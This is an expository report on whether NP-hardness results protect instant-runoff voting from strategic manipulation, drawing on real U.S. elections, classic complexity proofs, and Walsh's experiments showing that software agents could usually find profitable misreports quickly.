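# Does computational hardness protect instant-runoff votes from manipulation by AI agents?

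## How instant-runoff voting works and how it can be manipulated

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Each round of counting eliminates the candidate with the fewest top choices and transfers that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on each. Counting ends when one candidate has a majority of the ballots still in the count. Australians elect their House of Representatives this way. Americans call the method ranked-choice voting, a label they also use for its multi-winner relative, the single transferable vote (STV). *Simpler Than You Think* (2026), a study of 110 real elections, reports that the two methods together reached about 14 million American voters in 52 jurisdictions by October 2025. IRV is STV with one seat to fill, and many theoretical papers write "STV" when they mean the one-seat version.

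Voters can sometimes gain by ranking dishonestly under instant-runoff voting (IRV) and practically every other ranked method, although advocates often tell them they can safely rank honestly because their vote will transfer if their favourite is eliminated. In 1989 three researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology suggested that a voter who could gain this way might still be unable to work out how, because the calculation would take too long. They had in mind voters with limited computing time. An AI agent (an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts on its own in a task) can also submit a ranking, and it can search through possibilities far faster than a person. How much it has to search depends on how the votes are counted, which is easiest to see in a real count.

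### A count in San Francisco

In 2020 seven candidates ran for the District 7 seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, pick up the race at the point where four have dropped out and Engardio, Melgar and Nguyen remain. The ballots then stood like this:

| First choice | Ballots | Engardio next | Melgar next | Nguyen next | Nobody next |
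|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engardio | 14,119 | – | 5,237 | 3,316 | 5,566 |
| Melgar | 11,652 | 4,050 | – | 5,708 | 1,894 |
| Nguyen | 10,855 | 2,251 | 6,909 | – | 1,695 |

Nobody has a majority of the 36,626 ballots, so Nguyen, in last place, is eliminated. Of Nguyen's ballots, 6,909 go to Melgar and 2,251 to Engardio. The other 1,695 name neither remaining candidate and are no longer counted; election officials call such ballots exhausted. Melgar beats Engardio, who led on first choices, by 18,561 to 16,370, a margin of 2,191.

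Deshpande and colleagues point out that Engardio would have won if the campaign had brought 798 new voters to the polls who ranked Nguyen first. Winning with new voters who ranked Engardio first would have taken 2,192. With the 798 extra ballots, Nguyen has 11,653, one more than Melgar, so Melgar is eliminated instead of Nguyen. Of Melgar's ballots, 4,050 then go to Engardio and 5,708 to Nguyen, and Engardio wins the last round by 18,169 to 17,361.

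Adding Nguyen ballots backfires if the campaign adds too many. These ballots stay with Nguyen to the end, so each extra one reduces Engardio's final lead of 808 by one vote. With 1,605 added ballots in total, Engardio still wins by one vote. With 1,606 the two tie, and with 1,607 Nguyen wins.

Even without new voters, Engardio could have won if some of his supporters had ranked him second instead of first. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives an example in which 800 of the 3,316 people who ranked Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar last swap their first two choices. Engardio falls to 13,319 first choices and Nguyen rises to 11,655. Melgar is eliminated, and Engardio beats Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363.

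The six-vote margin is small, and so is the room for error. At least 798 voters must switch to push Nguyen past Melgar. At 803, the final round is a tie at 17,366 votes each, and at 804 Nguyen wins it. Engardio therefore wins only if between 798 and 802 voters switch. The range for added ballots is wider, from 798 to 1,605, because each added ballot closes the gap between Nguyen and Engardio by one vote, while each switched ballot moves a vote from Engardio to Nguyen and closes it by two.

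A misreport is a submitted ranking that differs from the voter's true one. It is a profitable manipulation if it produces a winner whom the voter truly prefers to the winner under honest voting. Ballot addition means changing the result by adding new ballots while leaving the existing ones unchanged. The new ballots can be honest. For example, the 798 extra Nguyen voters could sincerely support Nguyen, even if Engardio's campaign had strategically brought them to the polls. Anyone with a ballot can misreport, but adding ballots requires either real turnout or a way to pose as several voters. Evidence that misreporting is easy, rare or hard to compute therefore doesn't establish the same for ballot addition, or vice versa.

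Both Engardio schemes use ballots to decide which rival goes out first, so that later transfers produce the intended result. This report calls that steering the elimination order. It is different from the step that *Simpler Than You Think* calls "candidate elimination", in which Deshpande and colleagues make the search for strategies manageable by first deleting every candidate who provably cannot affect the result. Candidate removal is a better name for that step, since it happens inside an algorithm and changes nobody's vote.

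### Compromising, burying and push-over

Voting theorists classify dishonest votes by how the voter changes their ranking, and Green-Armytage's *Strategic Voting and Nomination* uses two basic types. Compromising means ranking a candidate higher than you honestly would to get that candidate elected, usually because your real favourite cannot win. Burying means ranking a candidate lower than you honestly would so that someone you like better wins instead.

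IRV is open to compromising, in which voters rank another candidate above their favorite to stop one they like less from winning. In an example from Green-Armytage's online glossary, *Voting methods*, 36 voters rank Right, Center, Left; 34 rank Left, Center, Right; and 30 put Center first, split evenly over their second choice. Center is eliminated and Right beats Left by 51 to 49. If five of the Left voters put Center first instead, Left is eliminated with 29 ballots, and Center, the Left voters' second choice, beats Right, their last choice, by 64 to 36.

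Burying a rival, by contrast, does not help under IRV. Suppose 49 voters rank A, B, C; 24 rank B, A, C; 24 rank B, C, A; and 3 rank C, B, A. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B beats A by 148 points to 122 if everyone votes honestly. If the 49 A voters move B to last place, B falls to 99 points and A wins. Under IRV, the same change has no effect. C is eliminated first either way, and B then beats A by 51 votes to 49. Burying changes only the rankings below the candidate the voter is trying to help, and IRV uses those rankings only after that candidate has been eliminated.

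In push-over voting, a voter ranks a weak candidate high, hoping that candidate will knock out a strong rival and then lose to the voter's real favourite. The 800 Engardio supporters were doing this with Nguyen. Green-Armytage calls it a "paradoxical strategy", since it can mean ranking someone lower in order to elect them, and warns that under IRV it usually requires extremely precise coordination and information. The five-voter window in a race with over 36,000 ballots supports this warning.

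Engardio's 3,316 supporters who ranked Nguyen second need precision to elect Engardio, but far less of it to improve on the honest result, a Melgar win. If 800 of them switch to Nguyen, the false ballots work as push-over and Engardio wins. If 900 switch, the same ballots work as a compromise and elect Nguyen, whom these voters prefer to Melgar. Any number of switchers from 798 to 2,466 leaves the group better off than honest voting. Past 2,467, Engardio finishes last and is eliminated first, and Melgar wins after all. Overshooting is worse for Engardio's 5,237 supporters who ranked Melgar second, because it elects Nguyen, the candidate they like least.

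### When support and turnout backfire

Push-over works only because IRV is not monotone, as Electowiki's *Tactical voting* notes. A rule is monotone if ranking a candidate higher on some ballots, without reordering the other candidates, can never turn that candidate from winner into loser. The clearest American case is the August 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, which *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) examines. The Democrat Mary Peltola had 75,799 first choices, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,973 and 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

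If 6,000 of the people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Peltola would have lost the seat. Palin would have fallen to 52,973 first choices and been eliminated before Begich. Most of the Palin ballots that name a second choice would have gone to Begich, who would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. *The Australian Vote* (2025) explains that a candidate who wins on transfers from a rival needs that rival to be eliminated before the final round, and that a small swing among three closely matched candidates can change who is eliminated. In District 7 the reverse is true, and a losing candidate would have won with less support.

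Turning out to vote can backfire in the same way. Suppose that 6,000 Alaskans who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home. Palin would again have dropped out first, but Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. These voters would have got their second choice instead of their last if they had abstained. This is the no-show paradox, which Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams first studied. Adding ballots to an election carries the same risk, since adding these 6,000 changes the winner from Begich to Peltola, whom they all rank last.

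These openings for manipulation are rare. Graham-Squire and McCune searched 182 American elections from 2004 to 2022 in which no candidate had a first-round majority. Extra support could have made the winner lose in three of them, and less support could have made a loser win in two. One, the Alaska race, had a no-show paradox. In seven, some group of voters could have compromised successfully. Graham-Squire and McCune acknowledge that their search could have missed cases, and it seems to have missed one in District 7. They list that election only for the loser who wins with less support, but 900 voters could also elect Nguyen by switching, which meets their definition of a compromise failure, at least on the three-candidate table. Counting it would bring the compromise failures to eight of 182.

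Mohsin (2026) reports less reassuring results in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, a study of artificial elections in which voters and candidates sit along a single line, such as left to right, and voters prefer whoever is nearer. Under those conditions, IRV was highly vulnerable to the paradox, and more so as the number of candidates grew. The voters with most to gain from abstaining sit at the ends of the line. If enough far-left voters stay home, the leftmost candidate is eliminated early, that candidate's remaining ballots pass to the next candidate along, and that candidate survives to beat the centrist who would otherwise have won. In 100,000 random placements of five candidates, about 5.2% had the starting pattern for this sequence, and the paradox followed in about 19% of those, or roughly 1% of all placements. This is only one of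 several ways the paradox can occur. Real ballots are stronger evidence than these simulations, but they come largely from races in which few candidates had a chance, so the results may not apply to a crowded field.

Graham-Squire and McCune also argue that voters are unlikely to exploit such an opening, writing that trying to engineer one of these results "seems like an absurd strategy". Their best evidence is again from Alaska, where the same three candidates met again three months after the special election, with a fourth who drew under 2% of the vote. Supporters of Palin and Begich now had a complete count of the previous race, which was better information than a poll, but they barely changed how they voted. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) objects that the paradoxes can occur without deliberate strategy, because an endorsement or a scandal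 in an ordinary campaign can shift the same few thousand votes. That is a fair criticism of IRV, but it does not rebut the argument about deliberate strategy. People do not calculate how to produce these results, but it is harder to tell from an election result whether they are unable or unwilling to, and the difference matters a good deal once software can do the calculation for them.

### Hard to compute as a line of defence

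Replacing IRV with a better ranked method would not eliminate the possibility of manipulation. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that turns rankings into a single winner without using chance, and under which at least three candidates could win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one voter's ballot always decides the result, or there is some set of ballots at which a voter gets a better result by misreporting their preferences. The theorem does not show how often such situations arise, and it concerns only one voter changing one ballot. No single voter could have changed the result in District 7, where the smallest scheme needed 798 voters.

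Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted the theorem but suggested that a rule that can be manipulated in principle might still be safe in practice, because even a manipulator who knew every other ballot would take too long to work out how to use that knowledge. They wanted a rule that is easy to use but hard to manipulate, and compared this to cryptography, where decoding a message should be easy for its recipient and hard for everyone else.

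To define "hard" precisely, researchers used a measure from computer science, which is how fast a method's number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Counting an IRV election takes polynomial time. There are always fewer rounds than candidates, and each round takes one pass through the ballots, so doubling the candidates roughly doubles the work. Trying every possible ranking does not take polynomial time, because the number of rankings grows much faster. Three candidates allow 6 complete rankings, ten allow 3,628,800, and twenty allow about 2.4 billion billion.

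For many problems, an answer is easy to check but apparently hard to find. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" can be verified in polynomial time. "Is there a ranking I could submit that would make Engardio win?" is one of them, since anyone who has such a ranking can add it to the other ballots and rerun the count. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of them. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

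Bartholdi and colleagues used this measure to ask how hard it is for one voter, who knows all the other ballots, to find a ranking that elects a given candidate. For many familiar rules, a simple procedure makes it easy. The voter ranks that candidate first, then fills each place below with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking the first. If nobody fits at some place, no ranking will work. The procedure succeeds for plurality voting, the Borda count, and any other rule that scores the candidates in polynomial time, elects the top scorer, and never lowers a candidate's score for being ranked above more rivals.

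That last condition is a form of monotonicity, and IRV violates it. The recipe starts by putting your own candidate on top, which 800 Engardio supporters would have done better to avoid. The easy recipe therefore comes with no guarantee under IRV, but this does not show that IRV is hard to manipulate. The 1989 paper proved hardness for a different rule, second-order Copeland, a scoring system from chess tournaments. It ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat head to head and breaks ties by adding up the scores of the rivals each one has beaten. Under this rule, moving one name on a ballot can help a third candidate indirectly, and finding a winning ballot is NP-complete. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved hardness for IRV two years later.

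The 1989 paper acknowledges limits to its result. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it guarantees that some elections are hard to manipulate but doesn't show how many. Real elections might have a structure that makes them easy to manipulate. Shortcuts might also work well even though no method works quickly every time, and the paper concedes that such shortcuts "would weaken any practical import of our idea". Hardness also offers little protection when there are few candidates. The seven candidates in District 7 allow 5,040 complete rankings, and a computer can run the count for each of them.

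In the 1990s and 2000s, computer scientists applied the idea to software agents, which need a way to agree on a joint plan when they act together and can do so by voting. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, describes the hope that manipulation would be so difficult that agents "have little option but to report their true preferences". But in 2003 Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, had already given two reasons to expect more manipulation from software agents than from people. An expert has to write the strategy only once, and any number of agents can then run copies of it, including agents that vote on behalf of people who know nothing about voting theory. Software also has more computing power to search for a manipulation that works. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed redesigning voting rules to make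 this search even harder.

The only protection is the computing time needed to find a ranking that manipulates the result. Alaska's voters had the figures but didn't act on them. An AI agent with the same figures could test thousands of rankings before submitting one, so it is unclear whether the protection holds when the voter is an AI agent.

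## What the hardness proofs establish

In 1991, Bartholdi and Orlin proved that under the single transferable vote, even with one seat to fill, it is NP-complete to decide whether a voter who knows every other ballot can make a given candidate win.

The question of whether a voter can make a particular candidate win leaves out the voter's own preferences. To learn whether a profitable manipulation exists, the voter has to answer it for each candidate they prefer to the one who would win if they voted honestly. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007) point out in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* that this multiplies the work by at most the number of candidates, which is too little to turn an easy problem into a hard one.

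Plurality voting and the Borda count offer no such resistance, because the simple recipe from 1989 works on both. For this reason, Bartholdi and Orlin, quoted by Walsh, called STV "apparently unique among voting schemes in actual use today." Researchers have since found other resistant rules, including ranked pairs, a little-used rule based on head-to-head contests. Parkes and Xia (2012) recommend ranked pairs partly for this resistance in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*.

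### How a puzzle becomes an election

Bartholdi and Orlin proved hardness by showing how to translate exact cover by 3-sets, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into an election. A fast method for finding winning ballots would therefore also solve exact cover. Given a collection of items and a list of sets that each contain three of them, the task in exact cover is to pick sets so that every item appears in exactly one chosen set.

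Take six items and the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6} and C = {3, 4, 5}. The solution is A and B. Menton and Singh (2011), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, give a version of the construction that works for any such puzzle. For this one it produces an election with 24 candidates and 735 voters, not counting the manipulator. With descriptive names in place of their algebraic ones, it looks like this:

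| Candidate | First choices | Where the ballots go next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 36 | – |
| Rival | 35 | Favourite |
| Items 1 to 6 | 34 each | Rival, then Favourite |
| Limit | 34 | Rival, then Favourite |
| Yes-A | 22 | 2 to No-A, 1 to Cover-A, 19 to Store-A |
| No-A | 22 | 2 to Yes-A, 1 to Skip-A, 19 to Store-A |
| Cover-A | 23 | 2 each to items 1, 2 and 3; 17 to Skip-A |
| Skip-A | 23 | 2 to Limit, 21 to Cover-A |
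| Store-A | 36 | Rival, then Favourite |

Sets B and C each have five candidates that follow the same pattern as those in set A. The Yes, No, Cover and Skip candidates start with four more votes in B than in A, and eight more in C than in A, so the count deals with A first, then B, then C.

The manipulator wants Favourite to win. Every ballot except Favourite's own 36 ranks Rival above Favourite, so Favourite gains no votes until Rival drops out. The six items and Limit each start with 34 votes, one fewer than Rival. If any of them still has 34 after the transfers from the Yes, No, Cover and Skip candidates, it drops out before Rival, and its ballots give Rival a lead that Favourite can't overcome. All seven therefore need extra votes for Favourite to win.

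Suppose the manipulator ranks Yes-A first. Yes-A then has 23 votes to No-A's 22, so No-A drops out. Two of No-A's ballots go to Yes-A, raising it to 25, and one goes to Skip-A, raising it to 24. Cover-A is now last with 23 and drops out. Items 1, 2 and 3 gain two votes each and reach 36, which puts them above Rival. Yes-A drops out next, and the manipulator's ballot passes to its second choice. If that is Yes-B, the same sequence lifts items 4, 5 and 6 above Rival.

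Ranking No-C third has the opposite effect. Yes-C is eliminated first, then Skip-C, and two of Skip-C's ballots go to Limit, which raises it to 36 votes. No-C is eliminated next. Rival is then last with 35 votes, so its ballots go to Favourite, and Favourite wins. The ballot that makes Favourite win starts Yes-A, Yes-B, No-C, which is the solution to the puzzle.

Other choices fail. Taking A and C leaves item 6 with 34 votes, and taking all three sets leaves Limit with 34. Ranking Favourite first leaves Yes-A and No-A tied, so the choice between them depends on the tie-breaking rule instead of the voter.

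Menton and Singh's printed list of ballots needs a small repair. Five ballots from each Yes–No pair end up with Rival, which makes the count wrong. Ranking the matching Store candidate just above Rival on those ballots fixes this.

A larger puzzle works the same way. With *n* sets, the top *n* places on the ballot encode *n* yes-or-no choices, and Favourite can win only if one of the 2ⁿ patterns is an exact cover. The election needs only five candidates per set, one per item and three others. With fifty sets, there are more than a quadrillion patterns but fewer than 500 candidates.

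Computational hardness can also make manipulators harder to detect. *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (2014) adapts the construction to show that identifying possible manipulators under STV is also NP-complete.

### Weighted votes, margins and added voters

Bartholdi and Orlin's proof needs the number of candidates to grow without limit. Conitzer and colleagues found hardness in elections with few candidates when some votes count for more than others, as shareholders' votes do. Under STV with only three candidates, it is NP-complete to decide whether a coalition of weighted voters can elect its candidate. It is also NP-complete to decide whether the coalition can stop a particular candidate from winning, although the same problem is easy under the Borda count.

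Their proof encodes the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose 29 voters rank Q, P, R; 20 rank R, Q, P; and 20 rank P, R, Q. A coalition with 20 votes wants P to win. If it gives all 20 to P, R drops out, R's ballots transfer to Q, and Q wins. P wins only if Q drops out first, which requires P and R to have at least 30 votes each, so the coalition must give ten votes to each. Three members with 10, 6 and 4 votes can do this, but three with 8, 6 and 6 cannot, because each member must cast all its votes the same way. As in District 7, the coalition succeeds by giving votes to a rival, but here it also needs an exact split, which can be very hard to find when there are many members with large numbers of votes.

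If every vote counts the same, this source of hardness disappears, because all that matters is how many members cast each ranking. A coalition of *n* voters facing *m* candidates has at most (*n* + 1) to the power *m*! combinations to try, where *m*!, or *m* factorial, is the number of complete rankings. For any fixed number of candidates, that is polynomial in *n*. Trying them all can still be infeasible in practice, since the exponent is 120 with five candidates.

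Researchers also study manipulators who change other people's ballots, which is called bribery, or add voters, which is a form of control. Bribery is closely related to the margin of victory, the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently. In *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, Xia (2012) proved that computing this margin is NP-complete for IRV (which the paper calls STV) but easy for plurality with run-off, which keeps only the top two candidates after the first round. The two rules are identical when three candidates stand, so the difficulty must come from IRV's extra rounds.

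Altering 399 ballots in the District 7 count would have elected Engardio, while adding ballots would have taken 798, twice as many. Swapping Melgar and Nguyen on 399 ballots that ranked Melgar first and Nguyen second would have put Nguyen ahead of Melgar by 11,254 to 11,253. Melgar would then have been eliminated, and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 18,169 to 16,563. Melgar's supporters had no reason to make that swap, so a small margin indicates vulnerability to errors, fraud or bribery more than to strategic voting.

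Published margins of victory count different kinds of ballot changes. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017), in *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections*, include changed, added and deleted ballots, whereas *Advances in STV Margin Computation* (2026) counts only changed rankings. Neither margin gives the number of ballots someone would have to add to change the result.

The usual formal problem for adding voters starts with a pool of people who have not yet registered and whose rankings are already fixed. *Control Complexity in Fallback Voting* (2010) defines it as choosing at most *k* people from the pool to make a given candidate the sole winner. A campaign deciding which supporters to drive to the polls faces a similar problem. Parkes and Xia prove the problem NP-hard for ranked pairs, but that does not show whether it is hard for IRV. Bartholdi and Orlin's theorem does not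 show this either, because, as Parkes and Xia warn, hardness for one kind of strategic behaviour generally implies nothing about another.

Someone who can invent voters can give the new ballots any rankings, rather than drawing them from a fixed pool. The hardness of this version follows from Bartholdi and Orlin's result, because their manipulator adds one freely chosen ballot to a fixed set, which is the same problem with a limit of one new ballot. Finding the fewest ballots that would elect a candidate, as *Simpler Than You Think* does for real elections, must be at least as hard in the worst case, since anyone who knew that number would know whether one ballot was enough.

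### What the proofs leave open

Like the 1989 paper, all these results concern only the worst case, which is why Conitzer and colleagues call NP-hardness "only a weak guarantee." The puzzle election suggests how contrived the hard cases can be. A single ballot can change who drops out only when the lowest candidates are within a vote of each other, and the puzzle election is built to have such a near-tie for every set. Even one near-tie like this would be unusual in a large public election.

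The hardness proofs are worst-case results, but Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick noted in 1989 that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is too. That is a fair reply to the theorem, but it doesn't make hardness a stronger safeguard. Someone who relies on hardness needs manipulations to be hard to find in the manipulable elections that actually occur, and neither theorem establishes that. Parkes and Xia argue that "having a worst-case barrier is better than no barrier", which is true as long as nobody mistakes that barrier for security.

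There is already evidence that hard problems of this kind can be manageable on real ballots. Computing an IRV margin is NP-hard, but *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Teague and colleagues) presents an efficient algorithm that finds exact margins. Bartholdi and Orlin proved that recognising when an STV election violates monotonicity is NP-complete, and suggested that voters might find the flaw less threatening because it would be hidden. But Graham-Squire and McCune found examples by searching American election records.

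For a single voter, the difficulty also depends on the number of candidates. Trying every ranking would be quick in District 7 but soon becomes impractical in a larger field. The times below assume a million recounts a second:

| Candidates | Complete rankings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | about 0.0001 seconds |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3.6 seconds |
| 13 | 6,227,020,800 | 1.7 hours |
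| 20 | about 2.4 billion billion | about 77,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only twelve candidates in the time this one takes for ten. Most contests for public office have few enough candidates that this limit hardly matters, and better search methods skip most of the rankings.

The proofs also assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot, which is almost never true. Bartholdi and colleagues chose this assumption because a safeguard should hold against a well-informed opponent. If the problem is hard with complete information, it is in general at least as hard with less, because complete information is the special case with no uncertainty.

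Uncertainty about other votes can make even small elections hard to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a voting rule that is hard for weighted coalitions to manipulate is also hard for one ordinary voter who knows only the probabilities of how others will vote. Their argument allows some votes to be perfectly correlated, so a block of people who will all vote the same way, but in a way the manipulator cannot predict, acts as one heavy vote. This too is a worst-case result, and it concerns exact answers. A manipulator who would accept an estimate could simulate a few thousand plausible elections and submit the ballot that did best.

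### Software agents as voters

Conitzer and colleagues were thinking of software when they wrote this in 2007. They repeated the 2003 paper's worries about copied strategies and computing power, and added that software agents may have fewer scruples because they are likely to vote more anonymously. A person whose neighbour knows their views may not want to be seen voting against those views. People may also feel obliged to vote for a school over a cigar factory. An anonymous voter doesn't face these pressures.

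They also thought weighted votes might matter more among agents, which can differ widely in what they represent. An agent acting for a thousand people might reasonably get a thousand votes, and the three-candidate hardness result would then apply. The result would not apply if each of those people instead had their own agent with one vote.

Votes among software systems can also have many more options. Menton and Singh mention recommender systems, automated planning and search engines that combine other engines' results as uses for such votes. A planning system might have to choose among hundreds of possible plans, far too many for the exhaustive search that works on a ten-candidate election.

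## Finding a profitable misreport for one voter

A voter who knows every other ballot can find a profitable misreport without trying every ranking, because most rankings lead to the same count. One ballot affects an IRV count only in a round where it changes who drops out. Conitzer and colleagues based a search method on this fact and published it in an appendix to their 2007 paper on weighted coalitions.

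The method simulates the count round by round and fills in the manipulator's ranking only when it affects who drops out. In each round, it finds the candidate who would drop out without the manipulator's vote, then checks whether that vote would save them. If not, the candidate drops out and the ranking stays unchanged. If so, the search splits into two branches. In one, the manipulator lets the candidate drop out. In the other, the manipulator ranks that candidate next, and someone else drops out. The manipulator's vote then stays with the saved candidate until they drop out, and the search doesn't split again until then.

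The method can leave open which candidate the manipulator's ballot supports until a round in which the vote makes a difference. If the ballot doesn't go to the bottom candidate, it goes to someone higher up, and the extra vote leaves the bottom candidate in last place. The method ends with a list of every candidate the manipulator could elect, and a small extension also gives a ballot for electing each one.

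### A search with four candidates

Suppose 22 people have voted as follows, and that when candidates tie for last place, the one later in the alphabet drops out.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | A, B, C, D |
| 6 | B, C, A, D |
| 4 | C, B, A, D |
| 3 | D, C, A, B |
| 1 | D, C, B, A |

The last voter prefers A, then B, then C, then D. If this voter votes honestly, D loses the tie with C and drops out, and D's four ballots go to C. B drops out next and B's six ballots also go to C, so C, the voter's third choice, beats A by 14 to 9.

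The search starts from the count without the last voter's ballot, in which A has eight votes, B has six, and C and D have four each. D would lose the tie and be eliminated, but one more vote for D would eliminate C instead, so the search branches into those two cases.

If the voter lets D be eliminated, C rises to eight votes. B is then last with six, and one vote cannot save B. After B is eliminated, C leads A 14 to 8, which one vote cannot overturn. C therefore wins in this case whatever ballot the voter casts.

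If the manipulator saves D by ranking D first, C is eliminated and C's four ballots transfer to B, giving B ten votes. D now has five votes, including the manipulator's, and is eliminated next. Of D's other four ballots, three go to A and one goes to B, which leaves A and B tied at 11. The manipulator's ballot then transfers and breaks the tie, so ranking A second elects A and ranking B second elects B.

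So the voter can elect their favourite by ranking their last choice first, which is push-over voting with a single ballot. The search went through eight sets of remaining candidates, whereas there are 24 complete rankings to try.

### How the work grows

A split produces one branch on which the ballot is free and one on which it is committed, and a committed ballot rules out any split in the next round. Let T(k) be the largest number of positions the search can need when k candidates remain and the ballot is free. Conitzer and colleagues show that

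T(k) ≤ 2 + T(k − 1) + T(k − 2).

Apart from the added 2, this is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. They grow by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.62. For m candidates and n voters, the running time is therefore at most proportional to (m + n) × 1.62ᵐ. Later papers usually shorten this to n × 1.62ᵐ, which makes little difference when voters outnumber candidates. The recurrence also gives exact limits:

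| Candidates | Complete rankings | Most positions the search can need |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 231 |
| 13 | 6,227,020,800 | 985 |
| 20 | about 2.4 billion billion | 28,655 |

At a million positions a second, the search takes less than 0.03 seconds for twenty candidates, while trying every ranking would take 77,000 years. The search time still grows exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem. Sixty candidates could require 6.6 trillion positions, or about eleven weeks at the same speed, and the puzzle elections with hundreds of candidates would still take too long to search.

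Conitzer and colleagues also describe elections in which the work does grow this fast. The candidates have one, two, three and so on first-choice votes, everyone else's second choice is the strongest candidate, and the manipulator can delay each elimination by exactly one round. With three or more candidates, the strongest wins whatever the manipulator does, so the search finds no profitable misreport. They expect that in a large election one voter could rarely save a candidate from elimination more than once. If the voter can't save anyone, the search amounts to a single count.

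### Walsh's experiments

The computer scientist Toby Walsh made the method faster by searching for a ballot that elects one chosen candidate, instead of listing everyone the manipulator could elect. The search abandons a branch as soon as the chosen candidate is eliminated, and stops when it finds a ballot that works. In the four-candidate election, the search for a ballot that elects A examines six positions instead of eight. The reduction is greater in larger elections. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), Walsh compared the two versions on random elections with 128 voters and 128 candidates. On average, the original examined 8.4 million positions and took 1.8 hours on a desktop computer of the time, while the new version examined 159,000 positions and took three minutes.

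Walsh ran the main experiments for that paper and for *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009). The numbers of voters and candidates each ranged from 1 to 128 in powers of two, with 1,000 elections for each combination. In each election, one manipulator who knew all the other ballots tried to elect a candidate whom Walsh had picked at random. The ballots came from several sources:

| Votes | How Walsh produced them | Growth in search cost per extra candidate |
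|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every ranking equally likely, each voter independent | Factor of 1.008 |
| Urn model | Each ballot makes the same ranking likelier for later voters | Factor of 1.001 |
| Single-peaked or single-troughed | Support falls, or rises, with distance from one point on a line | Very similar results |
| NASA | Samples from ten science teams' rankings of 32 trajectories for the Mariner spacecraft | Far below 1.62 |
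| Hiring committee | Samples from ten rankings of three candidates at the University of California, Irvine | Far below 1.62 |

In the urn model, Walsh set the correlation so that the second ballot had a 50% chance of matching the first. The 2009 paper reports that each of its millions of elections took at most a few minutes to solve, and most took a few seconds. It conjectures that one voter can easily find a manipulation, or prove that none exists, in any STV election with up to a hundred voters and a hundred candidates.

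The factor of 1.008 cannot describe the largest elections, though. At that rate, going from one candidate to 128 would only about triple the work, but in Walsh's own speed test the average rose from 1.24 positions with two voters and two candidates to 159,000 with 128 of each. That is roughly 10% more work each time one candidate and one voter are added, still far below the 62% in the worst case.

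Walsh plots the chance of success as curves and gives no overall rate. The chance fell as either voters or candidates increased, and it was substantial only when there were few of both. The curves overstate how often a voter can profit from misreporting, because the randomly chosen candidate would sometimes have won anyway and ties went in the manipulator's favor. Searches became slow only with many voters and many candidates, where one ballot could hardly ever change the result, so most of the slow searches had no successful manipulation to find. When a dozen software agents vote on a handful of plans, one ballot is more likely to change the result and the search is almost instant.

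The real voting records are weaker evidence than they seem, because Walsh had to add candidates to them. To get 128 candidates from the NASA data, Walsh made four copies of each trajectory and had each voter rank the copies in random order. The hiring committee data had only three candidates, so Walsh made more than forty copies of each. Neither set of rankings came from a public election. This hardly matters for ordinary public elections, because the worst-case limit is already low enough to settle the question. An election with twenty candidates never takes more than 28,655 positions to search, whatever the ballots look like. We learn something new from the experiments only about fields of several dozen candidates or more.

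In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), Walsh also looked for hard cases under a different rule, veto, in which each voter vetoes one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Votes had different weights, and a coalition tried to elect one of three candidates. Walsh tested 10,000 elections for each setting. Even when the coalition was just large enough for the outcome to be in doubt, the search needed only a few branches.

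To make the problem hard, Walsh had every other voter veto the coalition's candidate and gave the coalition exactly twice their total weight. The coalition then had to divide its vetoes exactly in half between the two rivals, which is the partition problem again. The search became much harder when the members' weights were large compared with the number of members. But the problem became easy again if just one of the other voters, with about as much weight as a coalition member, vetoed at random. Walsh argues informally, without a proof, that when voters act independently, hard cases become exponentially rarer as the coalition grows.

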